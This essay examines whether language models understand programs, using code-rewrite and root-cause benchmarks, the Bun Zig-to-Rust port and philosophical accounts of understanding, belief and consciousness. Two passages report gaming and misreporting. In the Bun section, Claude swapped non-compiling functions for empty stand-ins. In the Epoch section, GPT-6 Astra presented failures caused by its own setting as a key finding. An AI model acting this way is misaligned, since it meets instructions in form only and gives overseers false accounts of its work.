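The evidence is better for a later model. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether a programmer's reorganisation of some code had broken it. It was right 94% of the time on the first attempt, and behaviour-preserving rewrites barely affected its results. However, it missed one fault on every one of its five attempts, and according to the study, stability under these rewrites doesn't rule out memorisation.

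Stability under rewriting is a good sign that a model follows what the code does, which helps to justify trusting its predictions. But even perfect stability wouldn't show that the model could explain them, since the Python interpreter has it too and can't explain the programs it runs.

### What a model's answer depends on

A more revealing failure occurs when a model ignores something that the program's behaviour depends on. To look for this, Hooda and colleagues cut off working programs partway through and asked ten models to finish them. They also had each model complete a rewritten version of the same program, then ran and compared the two completions. They call the rewritten versions "counterfactuals" because the comparison tests what a model would have written if the code had looked different. The models themselves didn't have to answer any what-if questions.

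In one example, the program had to choose the larger of two numbers. StarCoder, an open model for code, was given a condition that was true when the left number was larger, and it correctly used the left number in the first branch and the right number in the second. When the condition was reversed, so that it was true when the left number was *not* larger, StarCoder wrote the same branches, which were now the wrong way round.

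StarCoder's training data suggest a reason, since `>` appears there 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed the share of correct completions by 17 points, while the reverse replacement changed it by less than 2. So StarCoder seems to have relied partly on what usually follows a comparison. This is a serious failure on Grimm's version of the knowledge-of-causes account, and on nearly any explanatory-grasp account, because the model didn't grasp that the right code in each branch depends on the condition.

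Across models and rewrites, up to 34% of results changed, in either direction. The effect was generally smaller in larger models. With random variable names, 25% of results changed for the smallest Llama 2 model and 14% for the largest. All ten models are now old, and the test suits them better than it suits models that reason before they write.

The same kind of rewriting can test whether a model can find a fault. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, put a single fault into each of about 1,300 Java and Python programs, for example by making a loop stop one step early. They told ten models what the program should do and asked for the number of the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they added things that don't affect how the program runs, such as misleading comments, misleading names or code that never executes, and asked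 again. Across 750,013 tasks, the models failed to find the same fault again in 78% of cases.

One of the programs solves the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the bug, a loop that stopped early. The researchers then renamed the board `final_result`, renamed the function `howManyQueens`, and added a comment saying that it counts the queens on the board. Claude then blamed a harmless line elsewhere.

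It is hard to say how much of the 78% reflects poor understanding. Most of the models weren't good at the original task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best, found between 32% and 59% of the Python faults, depending on their kind. Some of its successes may have been lucky, and it might have missed a few of those faults if the researchers had repeated the question without changing the code.

The test also required the right line number in programs that averaged about 250 lines. Unless the prompt numbered the lines, a model could find the faulty statement and still miscount. Counting errors would fit several of the results. Models found faults near the top of a program far more often than faults near the bottom, and adding comments or unused code, which shifts line numbers, hurt performance more than misleading names did. But even with only misleading names, the models found just 29% of the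 faults again, so miscounting is unlikely to explain all the failures.

The simplest knowledge-of-causes account requires a model to name the faulty line. If a model names the right line but would have named another had the variables been renamed, we may doubt that it knew the cause. Pritchard's scientist is in a similar position, because her instrument could easily have been broken, yet both Pritchard and Sliwa think she understands. If they are right, a model that fails once the variables are renamed may still have understood the original fault. Whether it did depends on how it found the fault, by following the loop or by recognising a familiar puzzle from its variable names.

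### Would programmers pass?

Misleading names affect people too. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska themselves cite a 2019 study of programmers by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, whose title states its result: *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*. If someone swapped the names `total` and `count` in `mean_positive`, a good programmer would read it more slowly and might make a mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that she didn't truly understand Python. So sensitivity to names doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks understanding.

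The comparison favors the models less than it may seem to, because being slow is different from being wrong. A programmer who finds a name odd can ignore it and trace the loop. A model can do something similar only if it has room to write out the steps, and Qwen3-235B's results in *SCRBench* suggest how much that can matter. A fair comparison would give programmers a time limit or give models a generous one. Reid and Vempala compared models with students on the same questions, but the studies of rewriting didn't test people on the altered programs, so we can't tell from them whether 78% is much worse than a tired programmer would do.

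People also have good reason to trust comments. A comment that says a function counts queens is a statement by whoever wrote it, and in most software it would be helpful. But a reader who blames a line inside `if False:` for a wrong result is mistaken about what the result depends on, because that line never runs. A model made this mistake in one of Haroon and colleagues' examples. The program simulated a car that moved vertically by the wrong amount, and the model blamed unused code for logging sensor readings.

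An inconsistent model may still understand something. SemCoder, a small model trained to reason about how programs run, correctly predicted the outputs of 48% of the contest programs in their original form, and of another 37% only in some rewritten form. Extra attempts must account for part of that 37%, but the model plainly had some ability to handle those programs. It may have a mechanism that follows the code alongside shortcuts that sometimes override it, as Wu, Geiger and Millière found in their small network. Khalifa and Wei both allow for partial understanding, although neither would call a model's understanding good if renaming a variable could undo it.

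Whether newer models still have the problem depends on the test. Rewriting short programs barely affected Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Haroon and colleagues used longer programs and found that successive versions of Claude and Gemini improved by only one or two points, but the newest model they tried was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The right cause without the path

Someone who finds the faulty line in an eight-line function can usually see how it causes the wrong result. But in a large system, a person can identify the faulty component without knowing how the failure spread from it, like the boy in the house-fire example. In 2026, several groups of engineers built tests that can detect when a model does this.

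Many online services consist of dozens of microservices, small programs that call one another. When one fails, others that depend on it may fail too, so engineers look for the "root cause", where the trouble began. Older tests required a model only to name it. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that such tests can't show whether a correct answer came from reasoning about the evidence or from "keyword luck". In its 400 cases, a model therefore also earns credit for the key evidence its reasoning covers.

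Grading a causal path requires knowing the true one. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) caused the failures themselves in *OpenRCA 2.0*, so they could trace the damage forward from cause to symptom instead of guessing backward, much as an interventionist would recommend. In 500 cases, eleven leading models named at least one correct root cause 76.0% of the time, but connected it to the symptom by a verified causal path only 61.5% of the time. So in about a fifth of the cases where a model named a correct cause, it didn't correctly explain how that cause had led to the failure.

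This comes close to directly testing the difference between knowing why and understanding why. On the simple knowledge-of-causes account, a model that names the right service for good reasons already understands why the system failed. Pritchard and Lawler would deny this when the path is missing or wrong, and Khalifa would call the model's understanding minimal at best.

Some tests of paths are less demanding than others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) checks whether each step of a proposed path follows a real connection in a map of the system, so a path can pass even if the fault never travelled along it.

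In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) had language-model agents investigate faulty databases and checked what each agent had looked at before it answered. In the main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, without any error message. Because of a date error, the system used the previous day's exchange rates, which distorted the payments, then the revenue figures, and finally the dashboard. Two agents blame the exchange rates, but one examined the rates and payments and traced the connections between the tables, while the other looked only at the dashboard and a log, and guessed. Kwok and colleagues count a correct answer as supported only if the agent inspected at least half of the accepted path.

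| Model | Correct cause | Correct and supported | Share of correct answers without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

The better models found many more causes than the weaker ones, but about the same share of their correct answers lacked support.

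A more detailed result suggests that many of the unsupported answers, which Kwok and colleagues call "lucky guesses", weren't guesses. All 75 came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message. Models correctly diagnosed a silent fault, like the one behind the dashboard, in 105 cases, and they had inspected enough of the path in every one. Both correct and unsupported answers became rarer when the researchers replaced the precise symptom with a vague one and withheld the logs.

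An error message that names a missing column gives an agent good reason to blame that column. The agent then knows the cause from a reliable source but hasn't traced how it led to the failure, like the boy who believes the fire chief or the support assistant with the engineer's note. Its correct diagnosis isn't luck, and Sliwa could credit the agent with some understanding. When no message identified the cause, the agents that succeeded had examined the path from cause to failure themselves.

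An agent can open the right table without understanding what it shows, or reach the right answer by a path the graders didn't expect. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and found that in 7 of their 64 tasks an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold. They could also test whether an agent understands how the cause led to the symptom by asking what-if questions about the steps in between. For instance, would the dashboard still have been wrong if the payments table had used its own stored exchange rates?

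Rewarding a model for how it investigates may help it find the cause. When Kwok and colleagues rewarded a smaller model in training for inspecting the evidence behind its correct answers, its accuracy on new cases rose from 29% to 37%, and the share of its correct answers supported by evidence it had inspected rose from 84% to 95%. When they trained it to imitate ideal investigations instead, accuracy fell to 17%, and more than half of its correct answers lacked that support. Imitating good investigations evidently doesn't teach a model to investigate, which is roughly what Hills would expect of someone who memorised other people's explanations.

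Models can also identify part of the causal chain behind a failure but miss its root cause. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examines 100 failed diagnoses by a simple agent. In 43 of them, the true cause appeared in the agent's reasoning or list of candidate causes, but the agent dropped it or ranked another candidate higher. In the other 57, the agent stopped before it reached the true cause. The study describes such diagnoses as "descriptively correct but causally incomplete". For our function, the equivalent would be saying that it returned 3.33 because `count` was 3. That is true and explains the division, but a programmer who stopped there wouldn't know which line to move.

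## Does understanding a program include knowing what it is for?

A programmer who has traced the 3.33 to the position of `count += 1` may still not know whether to move the line. Suppose an insurer uses the same code. Each number in the list is one customer's loss for the year, with gains as negative numbers, and the insurer pays for losses only. For [4, -2, 6] it pays 4, nothing and 6, so the average payout per customer is 10/3, or about 3.33. For [-2] the function correctly returns 0, because the only customer made a gain. The function does what the insurer needs, despite its misleading name, so moving `count += 1` inside the `if` would introduce a bug.

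The run is the same in both cases. `total` and `count` go through the same values, and a debugger would find the same causes. So someone can understand why the function returned 3.33 without knowing whether 3.33 was a mistake.

Someone who asks "why does it count negative numbers?" may want to know how the code works or what reason the programmer had. The answer to the first question is that the count line runs for every number. The answer to the second depends on the programmer. The insurer's programmer counted negative numbers because customers without a loss are still customers, while the programmer who wrote the original function counted them by mistake.

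Tests don't always show what a function is for. `assert mean_positive([4, 6]) == 5` passes whichever purpose the function has. A test that expects 5 for [4, -2, 6] would fail, but the programmer would then have to decide whether the code or the test was wrong.

Whether understanding a program includes knowing its purpose depends on what someone is trying to understand. They can explain the program's output without knowing its purpose, but they need to know the purpose to judge whether the output is wrong or to decide what to change.

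### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers' main product is their own knowledge of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a "theory", in the sense used by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it intelligently and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

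Naur thinks that a programmer with the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documents. Suppose a shop uses the repaired `mean_positive` to report its average purchase, and records refunds as negative numbers. The programmer can relate the code to the shop by saying which lines deal with refunds and how. She can justify each part, for example by explaining why refunds shouldn't count as purchases. And she can respond sensibly when the shop wants something new. If it starts giving away free samples and recording them as purchases of 0, these will lower the average with the test `x >= 0` but not with `x > 0`. Both versions run without errors, so the choice between them depends on what the shop's manager wants to learn from the average.

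This is a demanding kind of objectual understanding, because it covers the shop as well as the code. Naur compares it to having Newton's theory of mechanics. Someone who knows that force equals mass times acceleration must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other things it applies to. Hills's account of understanding-why also requires handling new cases, but the similarities that matter to Naur are between things in the world, such as a free sample and a purchase.

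Naur argues that nobody can fully write such a theory down, because it depends on recognising similarities for which people cannot state criteria, as with faces, tunes or the taste of wine. A program therefore "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running for years, but nobody can respond intelligently to a request for changes. He calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and would prefer that a new team discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

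This argument overlooks that a reader may be able to work out much of what a document's authors knew but couldn't state in it. Naur comes close to admitting this when he warns that a revived theory may differ from the original, since a different theory is still a theory. The comparison with faces also works less well than it did in 1985, because software now learns to recognise faces from examples, although nobody wrote down the criteria. So if language models can't acquire theories of programs, the reason isn't that such theories can't be reduced to rules.

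### The compiler handed to a second team

Naur's main evidence is a case from experience. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's. Under a contract, group B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

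Group B proposed ways to add the extensions, and group A reviewed them. In several major cases, group B had ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and had designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity and power. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

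Naur concludes that the text and documentation couldn't convey the theory. In *Holding A Theory*, Dominic Fox argues instead that group B had the information, since the facilities were in the documentation, but didn't know which parts of it mattered. Fox thinks a theory is spread across people, source files, documents and running systems, and that better documents could help newcomers find the right places. Fox's reading seems better. The case shows that those documents weren't enough for those readers, which is a teaching problem and may have a solution.

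### Can a language model have the theory?

Programmers have returned to Naur's essay to argue about language models. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that models can't have theories because people build theories by doing the work, while models only take in the output of that work. On this view, a model only appears to explain a program.

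But Ryle and Naur describe a theory by what its owner can do. If a model reliably explained a program, answered questions about it and handled requests for changes, Dave would need some further condition to deny that it had a theory. Coding agents also do more than take in finished work. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) examined 29,260 records of agents at work and found that about a quarter of the lines of code they wrote were "probes", which agents run to find something out.

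In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks you can watch agents build theories. Their logs show them forming a hypothesis about how a system works, testing it and revising it. He often races them to find a bug, and sometimes they win. He doesn't believe anyone could debug a million lines of code without a theory. He allows that a model might borrow theories of similar programs from its training data, and that agents might struggle with very unusual software.

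Conrad Irwin makes a more specific objection in *Why LLMs Can't Build Software* (2025), written for Zed, a company that makes a code editor. He argues that good engineers compare a mental model of what the code should do with one of what it does. Language models can't maintain both, he says, so when a test fails they can only guess whether to change the code or the test. He attributes this to their overlooking missing context, giving too much weight to recent text and inventing details.

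*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* provides some evidence that a coding agent represents more than the program it is editing. Probes could recover properties of that program and also of later versions the agent hadn't yet written. But representing code, even future code, isn't the same as representing what the user needs and comparing the code with it.

Models can often infer a program's purpose from the program itself. In *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, Sweigart (2025) gave ChatGPT a game of about 170 lines in which every name was meaningless, and ChatGPT identified the game. The code may have been in its training data, so the result is only suggestive. Ordinary software provides much more evidence of its purpose through meaningful names, tests, comments and a history of changes.

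This evidence can be misleading. In the insurer's case, a model that relied on the name `mean_positive` would "repair" correct code. If it searched the codebase and found the line `average_payout = mean_positive(losses)`, it could work out that the name was the mistake. To test whether a model grasps purpose, researchers could give it the same function in both settings and check whether it moves the count line only in the first.

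Evidence of a program's purpose often doesn't exist yet. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) points out that a short request, say for a login page, leaves most of the specification open, and that engineers discover the rest as they work. A human programmer would face the same gaps but could ask about them. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, gave 23 models the same three programming tasks and found that they tended to fill gaps with habitual choices. In 69 of 83 runs through the models' APIs, they added unrequested fields recording when an item was created. Many programmers would add these fields too, and they are often useful, but a model that adds them whatever the task is relying on what programs usually need. Two of the newest GPT models kept to the data the prompt described.

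### Starting from scratch every session

Critics and defenders largely agree that memory is a problem for agents. Goedecke thinks agents' biggest weakness is that they can't keep a theory once they have built it. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, points out that on Naur's view the programmer has to hold the theory, because the model's weights are fixed. The agent starts each new session without the theory, as Naur's group B did.

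Burke prefers a rival view from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that good prose can convey the theory of a program. Burke has designed a language that keeps explanation, code and tests in one file, but he leaves experiments on whether it helps to future work. Monperrus goes further and reverses Naur's position, arguing that the theory has to be mainly in the code because agents remember nothing between sessions. For example, an agent that needed to create channels in a messaging app ran a short program to see what the app sent back, then wrote code to read replies of that form. Later agents can use that code and check that it still works.

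Monperrus uses "knowledge" in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, in which a library contains knowledge even when nobody reads it. Understanding doesn't seem to work that way, because a library doesn't understand its books. Stored code and notes can at most help the next agent understand the program. They also record some things better than others. A test can record that [4, -2, 6] should give 5, and a machine can keep checking this, but the test doesn't record that the shop's manager wanted to know the size of a typical purchase.

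Forgetting doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, either. A programmer who lost her memory every night might understand a system well by each afternoon, if she could read fast enough. An agent should be judged on how good a theory of the system it can build within one session, and the people best placed to judge are those who already have such a theory. Goedecke does this informally, rejecting about 80% of what his agents produce because it doesn't fit his own picture of the system. Only about 10% ends up in his work. But he is one engineer, who runs several agents at once and expects to discard most of their output, and he doesn't say how a new colleague would do.

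### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most impressive large task on record seems to favour the models, though it may not settle the question. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

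Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and they tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked on the translation at the same time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults in it. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, were in a third language, so they didn't need to be changed to test the Rust version. Sumner merged the new code once it had passed all of them.

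Some of the reviews are good evidence of understanding-why. In one, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The reviewing copy of Claude explained that the library closes connections a little later, so the library would use memory that was no longer valid and then free it a second time. Claude identified the cause and explained how it would lead to the failure, even though the code had compiled without errors and Claude hadn't seen the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

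The port shows much less about whether Claude knew what Bun is for, because the task was to make the new program behave like the old one, which required no knowledge of Bun's users. A faithful port of `mean_positive` would still return 3.33 for [4, -2, 6]. Claude copied at least one existing fault from the Zig code into the Rust version, where it later caused crashes.

Claude's mistakes also suggest a weaker grasp of purpose than of code. When Sumner asked it to get all the parts of the program to compile, it replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. Elsewhere it left a temporary value of 64 where the original would have had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the limit. The tests missed this error, which was one of 19 known faults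 that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most of the others, though, had more to do with code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

Even a large set of tests needs someone who knows what the tests are for. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the test failed. According to its title, the test was meant to ensure that Bun reported an error "instead of crashing". The failure alone doesn't answer Irwin's question of whether to fix the code or the test, but anyone who knows the test's purpose can see that the new behaviour is an improvement and that the test should change.

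So the understanding behind the port came from Claude, the tests and Sumner. Claude supplied most of the detailed understanding of how the code works in both languages. The tests recorded years of decisions about what Bun should do, though not the reasons for them. Sumner knew why the rewrite was worth doing and which risks were acceptable, and noticed when Claude was following an instruction in a way that defeated its purpose. The combined system of engineer, tests and model understood Bun very well, but we can infer little from that about how Claude would have done without the other two. Sumner also had Claude keep the Rust close to the original Zig, so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new. Bun's team still had the theory of the program, which is what kept it alive in Naur's terms.

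A better test of whether Claude understands what the program is for would be to ask it for a new feature that no existing test covers, then have Bun's team review the design, as group A reviewed group B's designs.

### Work that no test suite checks

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own work, much of which isn't programming. It gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that newer versions still fell short of the employee standard, as did the four other models tested.

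The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one whose point was unclear. The similarity among Epoch's charts is the sort that Naur thought people recognise without being able to state the criteria. But the cluttered chart may reflect poor visual taste more than a failure to grasp what the chart was for, and a newly hired designer might also need a few attempts. Epoch already uses Fable 5.1 to make its basic charts.

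Another failure is much closer to the 3.33. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on what other models could do. Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. As with `mean_positive`, the program ran and produced a number that was misleading only because of what the experiment was meant to measure. Astra could have caught the mistake by checking one what-if case, whether those runs would still have failed under a higher limit.

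## Does understanding also require belief, the right history or conscious experience?

Suppose a model can explain the 3.33, predict what any change to `mean_positive` would do, and work out whether the function belongs to a shop or an insurer. Some philosophers would still deny that it understands the function, because it has no beliefs, because it learned about programs in the wrong way, or because it isn't conscious. Better performance wouldn't answer any of these objections.

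### Does a model believe anything?

Philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires belief. If understanding why the function returned 3.33 is a kind of knowledge, as Sliwa and Khalifa think, then a system without beliefs can't understand why it did, however good its explanations are.

One way to find out what a person believes is to offer a choice of bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They give four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

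| Criterion | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | "It returns 3.33 for [4, -2, 6]" is marked true |
| Coherence | The marks fit together logically and survive rephrasing | "It doesn't return 3.33 for [4, -2, 6]" is marked false |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state marks truth in every subject | The state also works for claims about cities |
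| Use | The model relies on the marks to produce its output | Reversing a mark changes which line the model blames |

Meeting one criterion for belief isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, and the probes were right over 80% of the time on common facts. But they didn't test negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added such sentences, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that accompanies truth only in simple affirmative sentences. Another group searched for coherent marks instead, but a mark could be coherent because it tracks something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe, which is also more or less coherent.

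There is also weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that models sometimes represent the truth of affirmative and negated sentences about cities along different directions. All these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. They show that beliefs are hard to find but don't establish that current models have none.

Programs would be good material for such tests. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on claims whose truth is known, and many people have usually written those claims down, so the probe may pick up familiarity instead of truth. If researchers write a new function, they can make any number of claims about it that nobody has written down before, and check them by running it. With `mean_positive`, they could also check whether the state marks "returns 5" as true, which would suggest that the state follows the function's name.

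### Understanding without belief

Chen and colleagues suggest that philosophers who treat understanding as knowledge could make an exception for machines, and accept representations that have the right causal or explanatory content but aren't beliefs. Dellsén, in *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, argues that people don't need beliefs to understand either.

The argument uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. Believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means treating it as given when deciding what to do or think in some context, as a defence lawyer may do with a client's innocence. Dellsén imagines Carrie, a physicist in a world where string theory is true. She explains physical phenomena with the theory as well as anyone, but she has doubts about its methods and doesn't feel that it is even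 approximately true. Dellsén thinks she still understands the structure of her world. Programmers often do something similar when they assume that a certain line is at fault and work out what would follow.

Park (2018), in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, objects that Carrie would have to say things like "the energy is missing because it went into extra dimensions, but I don't believe that", which is absurd. Park also argues that accepting a claim is a policy, and policies can be useful or useless but not true or false. If understanding consisted of accepting claims, we would therefore learn nothing about the world from it, just as two children who understand how Batman would beat Superman with Kryptonite haven't learned how anything works.

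The first objection seems to be about what Carrie can sensibly assert, and she could avoid the absurdity by saying "according to string theory". The second objection fails because, although treating the count line as the cause of the bug is a policy, the claim that it is the cause is still either true or false. Dellsén still requires that what someone accepts be approximately true, which rules out the Batman case and explains why a programmer who accepts the wrong diagnosis misunderstands the bug.

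Whether a language model can have beliefs depends largely on what "belief" means. A system that feels nothing can't have beliefs in Cohen's sense, but it could in Herrmann and Levinstein's, which doesn't mention feeling. Their "use" criterion is close to what Cohen calls acceptance. If Dellsén is right, a model that accepts the correct diagnosis without believing it could still understand the bug. It is less clear whether a model can adopt a policy of treating something as given, or only behaves as if it had.

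### Strawberries and source code

Another objection concerns a system's history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that puts a picture in "class 949". To learn what class 949 is, we would look at the classifier's history. Its training pictures for that class showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them meant strawberries by the label.

A model trained only on text is connected to strawberries less directly, through people who saw them and wrote about them. Some philosophers think this is enough, since we can refer to Napoleon although none of us has met him. Others think a model would need senses or an intention to communicate. So far they have argued mainly about language, and Chen and colleagues know of no general account of understanding based on such a requirement.

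Code looks like an easier case than words for physical things, such as "strawberry", because the text of `mean_positive` and the rules of Python together determine everything the function does. A model that reads the function has all of that text, and an agent can also run it. Chen and colleagues say that when the target of understanding is a virtual object, a history-based account should require contact with that object rather than with the outside world.

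Another of their examples shows where this advantage ends. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex. There is another, very similar Alex it has never met, and it would be in the same internal state if it had met that Alex instead. We may want to say that it understands only the first. Now suppose that a shop and an insurer both use the eight lines of `mean_positive`, and a model has read only the shop's copy. It knows equally well what the insurer's copy does, because the text is the same. But if it has learned that the shop's negative numbers are refunds, it still doesn't know that the insurer's are customers' gains. Refunds and gains, like strawberries, are outside the text. So if understanding requires the right history, a model's access to the code provides it for what a program does, but not for what the program is for.

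### Learning from text and learning from runs

Chen and colleagues suggest that, on a history-based account, a system may understand something more deeply if its connections to it are more numerous, direct or accurate. A model trained on recorded runs of programs should then have an advantage over one trained on source code alone, because its data came straight from the interpreter. The model trained on source code is still connected to what programs do, but indirectly, through programmers who run their code and mostly publish what worked. We are connected to Napoleon through historians in much the same way. Bender and Koller would reply that text alone carries no information about execution, but that is a claim about what a model can learn, and experiments can test it. Training on recorded runs helped Meta's small models predict outputs but not repair real bugs, so the more direct connection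 doesn't seem to deepen every kind of understanding.

Code also avoids the worry that synthetic data can improve a model's performance while weakening its link to the real world. A computer-generated program is real, unlike the strawberry in a computer-generated picture. Jin and Rinard's Karel model learned from random programs, but the grids in its training data still came from running them.

Philosophers disagree about whether a system with the right abilities also needs the right history to understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Jonathan Kvanvig's example of someone who reads a history book full of errors, and whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could understand the subject, while Pritchard and others think that such luck rules out understanding. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce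 a language model with exactly the same weights as a trained one. It would give the same answers about `mean_positive`, so a programmer who only wanted the bug fixed would have no reason to prefer the trained model.

History may still be needed to explain how a model can be wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators* reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that training, as a form of selection, gives a model's internal states functions, just as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. On this view, a state whose function is to represent `count` is wrong if it stands for 2 when `count` is 3. The states of the randomly generated model would have no functions, so they could not be wrong. But every language model in use has been trained, so this requirement excludes only imaginary models.

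### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument against machine understanding applies to any program, whatever its history. Searle made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in response to programs by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program would answer "no" if asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

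Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions about stories, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

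Searle does understand the English rules, which matters when the subject is code. If his rules were `mean_positive` written out in English, he would be following the loop himself and might well notice the bug. But the rules for running a language model would be a huge list of calculations using its weights. He could do them all and pass "3.33" out of the room without knowing that anyone had asked about a program. So the argument applies to a model's understanding of code as much as to its understanding of stories.

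The usual answer, called the "systems reply", is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that people who give the systems reply insist that the system understands without giving a reason.

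The memorising step doesn't rule out that the system understands, because the man could lack an ability that something inside him has. Similarly, a computer can simulate a second computer that runs software the first can't run directly, even though everything in the second is inside the first. But Searle is right that this possibility doesn't show that the system understands. The system's good answers show that only if understanding consists in what a system can do, which proponents of ability-based accounts accept and Searle denies.

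Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for intentionality, the property of being about something, and that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to have it. He doesn't quite claim that understanding requires consciousness. But Chen and colleagues think it plausible that a Chinese speaker has a different experience from the man in Searle's Chinese room, and that this is partly why we credit only the speaker with understanding.

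### Does seeing the bug have to feel like something?

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues for a link between understanding and consciousness. In one example, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all the dangers, but she grasps them only when a colleague gets lung cancer, and then she quits. In another, someone has checked every step of a proof without seeing how the conclusion follows, and after many attempts finally sees it. In both cases, the person's relevant beliefs stay the same. Bourget argues that conscious experience explains the change better than the inferences the person can draw. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees and adds that grasping can't be a kind of belief or knowledge.

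The proof example is much like that of a student who traces `mean_positive` correctly and only later sees why the result isn't 5. But when she sees why, she can also do new things, such as say which lists the bug would leave unaffected. Bourget accepts that grasping improves reasoning and decisions. If the student gained those abilities without any special experience, it is hard to see what her understanding of the function would lack.

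One of Bourget's own examples makes the requirement look too strict for code. The equation 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, but its binary version, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is much less so. Bourget argues that both would be equally obvious if we grasped the numbers themselves, and concludes that we mostly grasp numerals and the rules for handling them. If so, a programmer who correctly explains why a calculation with huge numbers went wrong may hardly grasp those numbers, yet we would still say she understands the error.

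Experience is a more plausible requirement for understanding something that is itself an experience, such as grief or the look of red. Even then, Chen and colleagues suggest, experience might be needed only to build the right internal model, and having that model would be the understanding. Knut Nordby, who studied colour vision but saw no colours, wrote that his theoretical knowledge couldn't help him understand their true nature. But he could presumably have understood a function that converts colour photographs to black and white.

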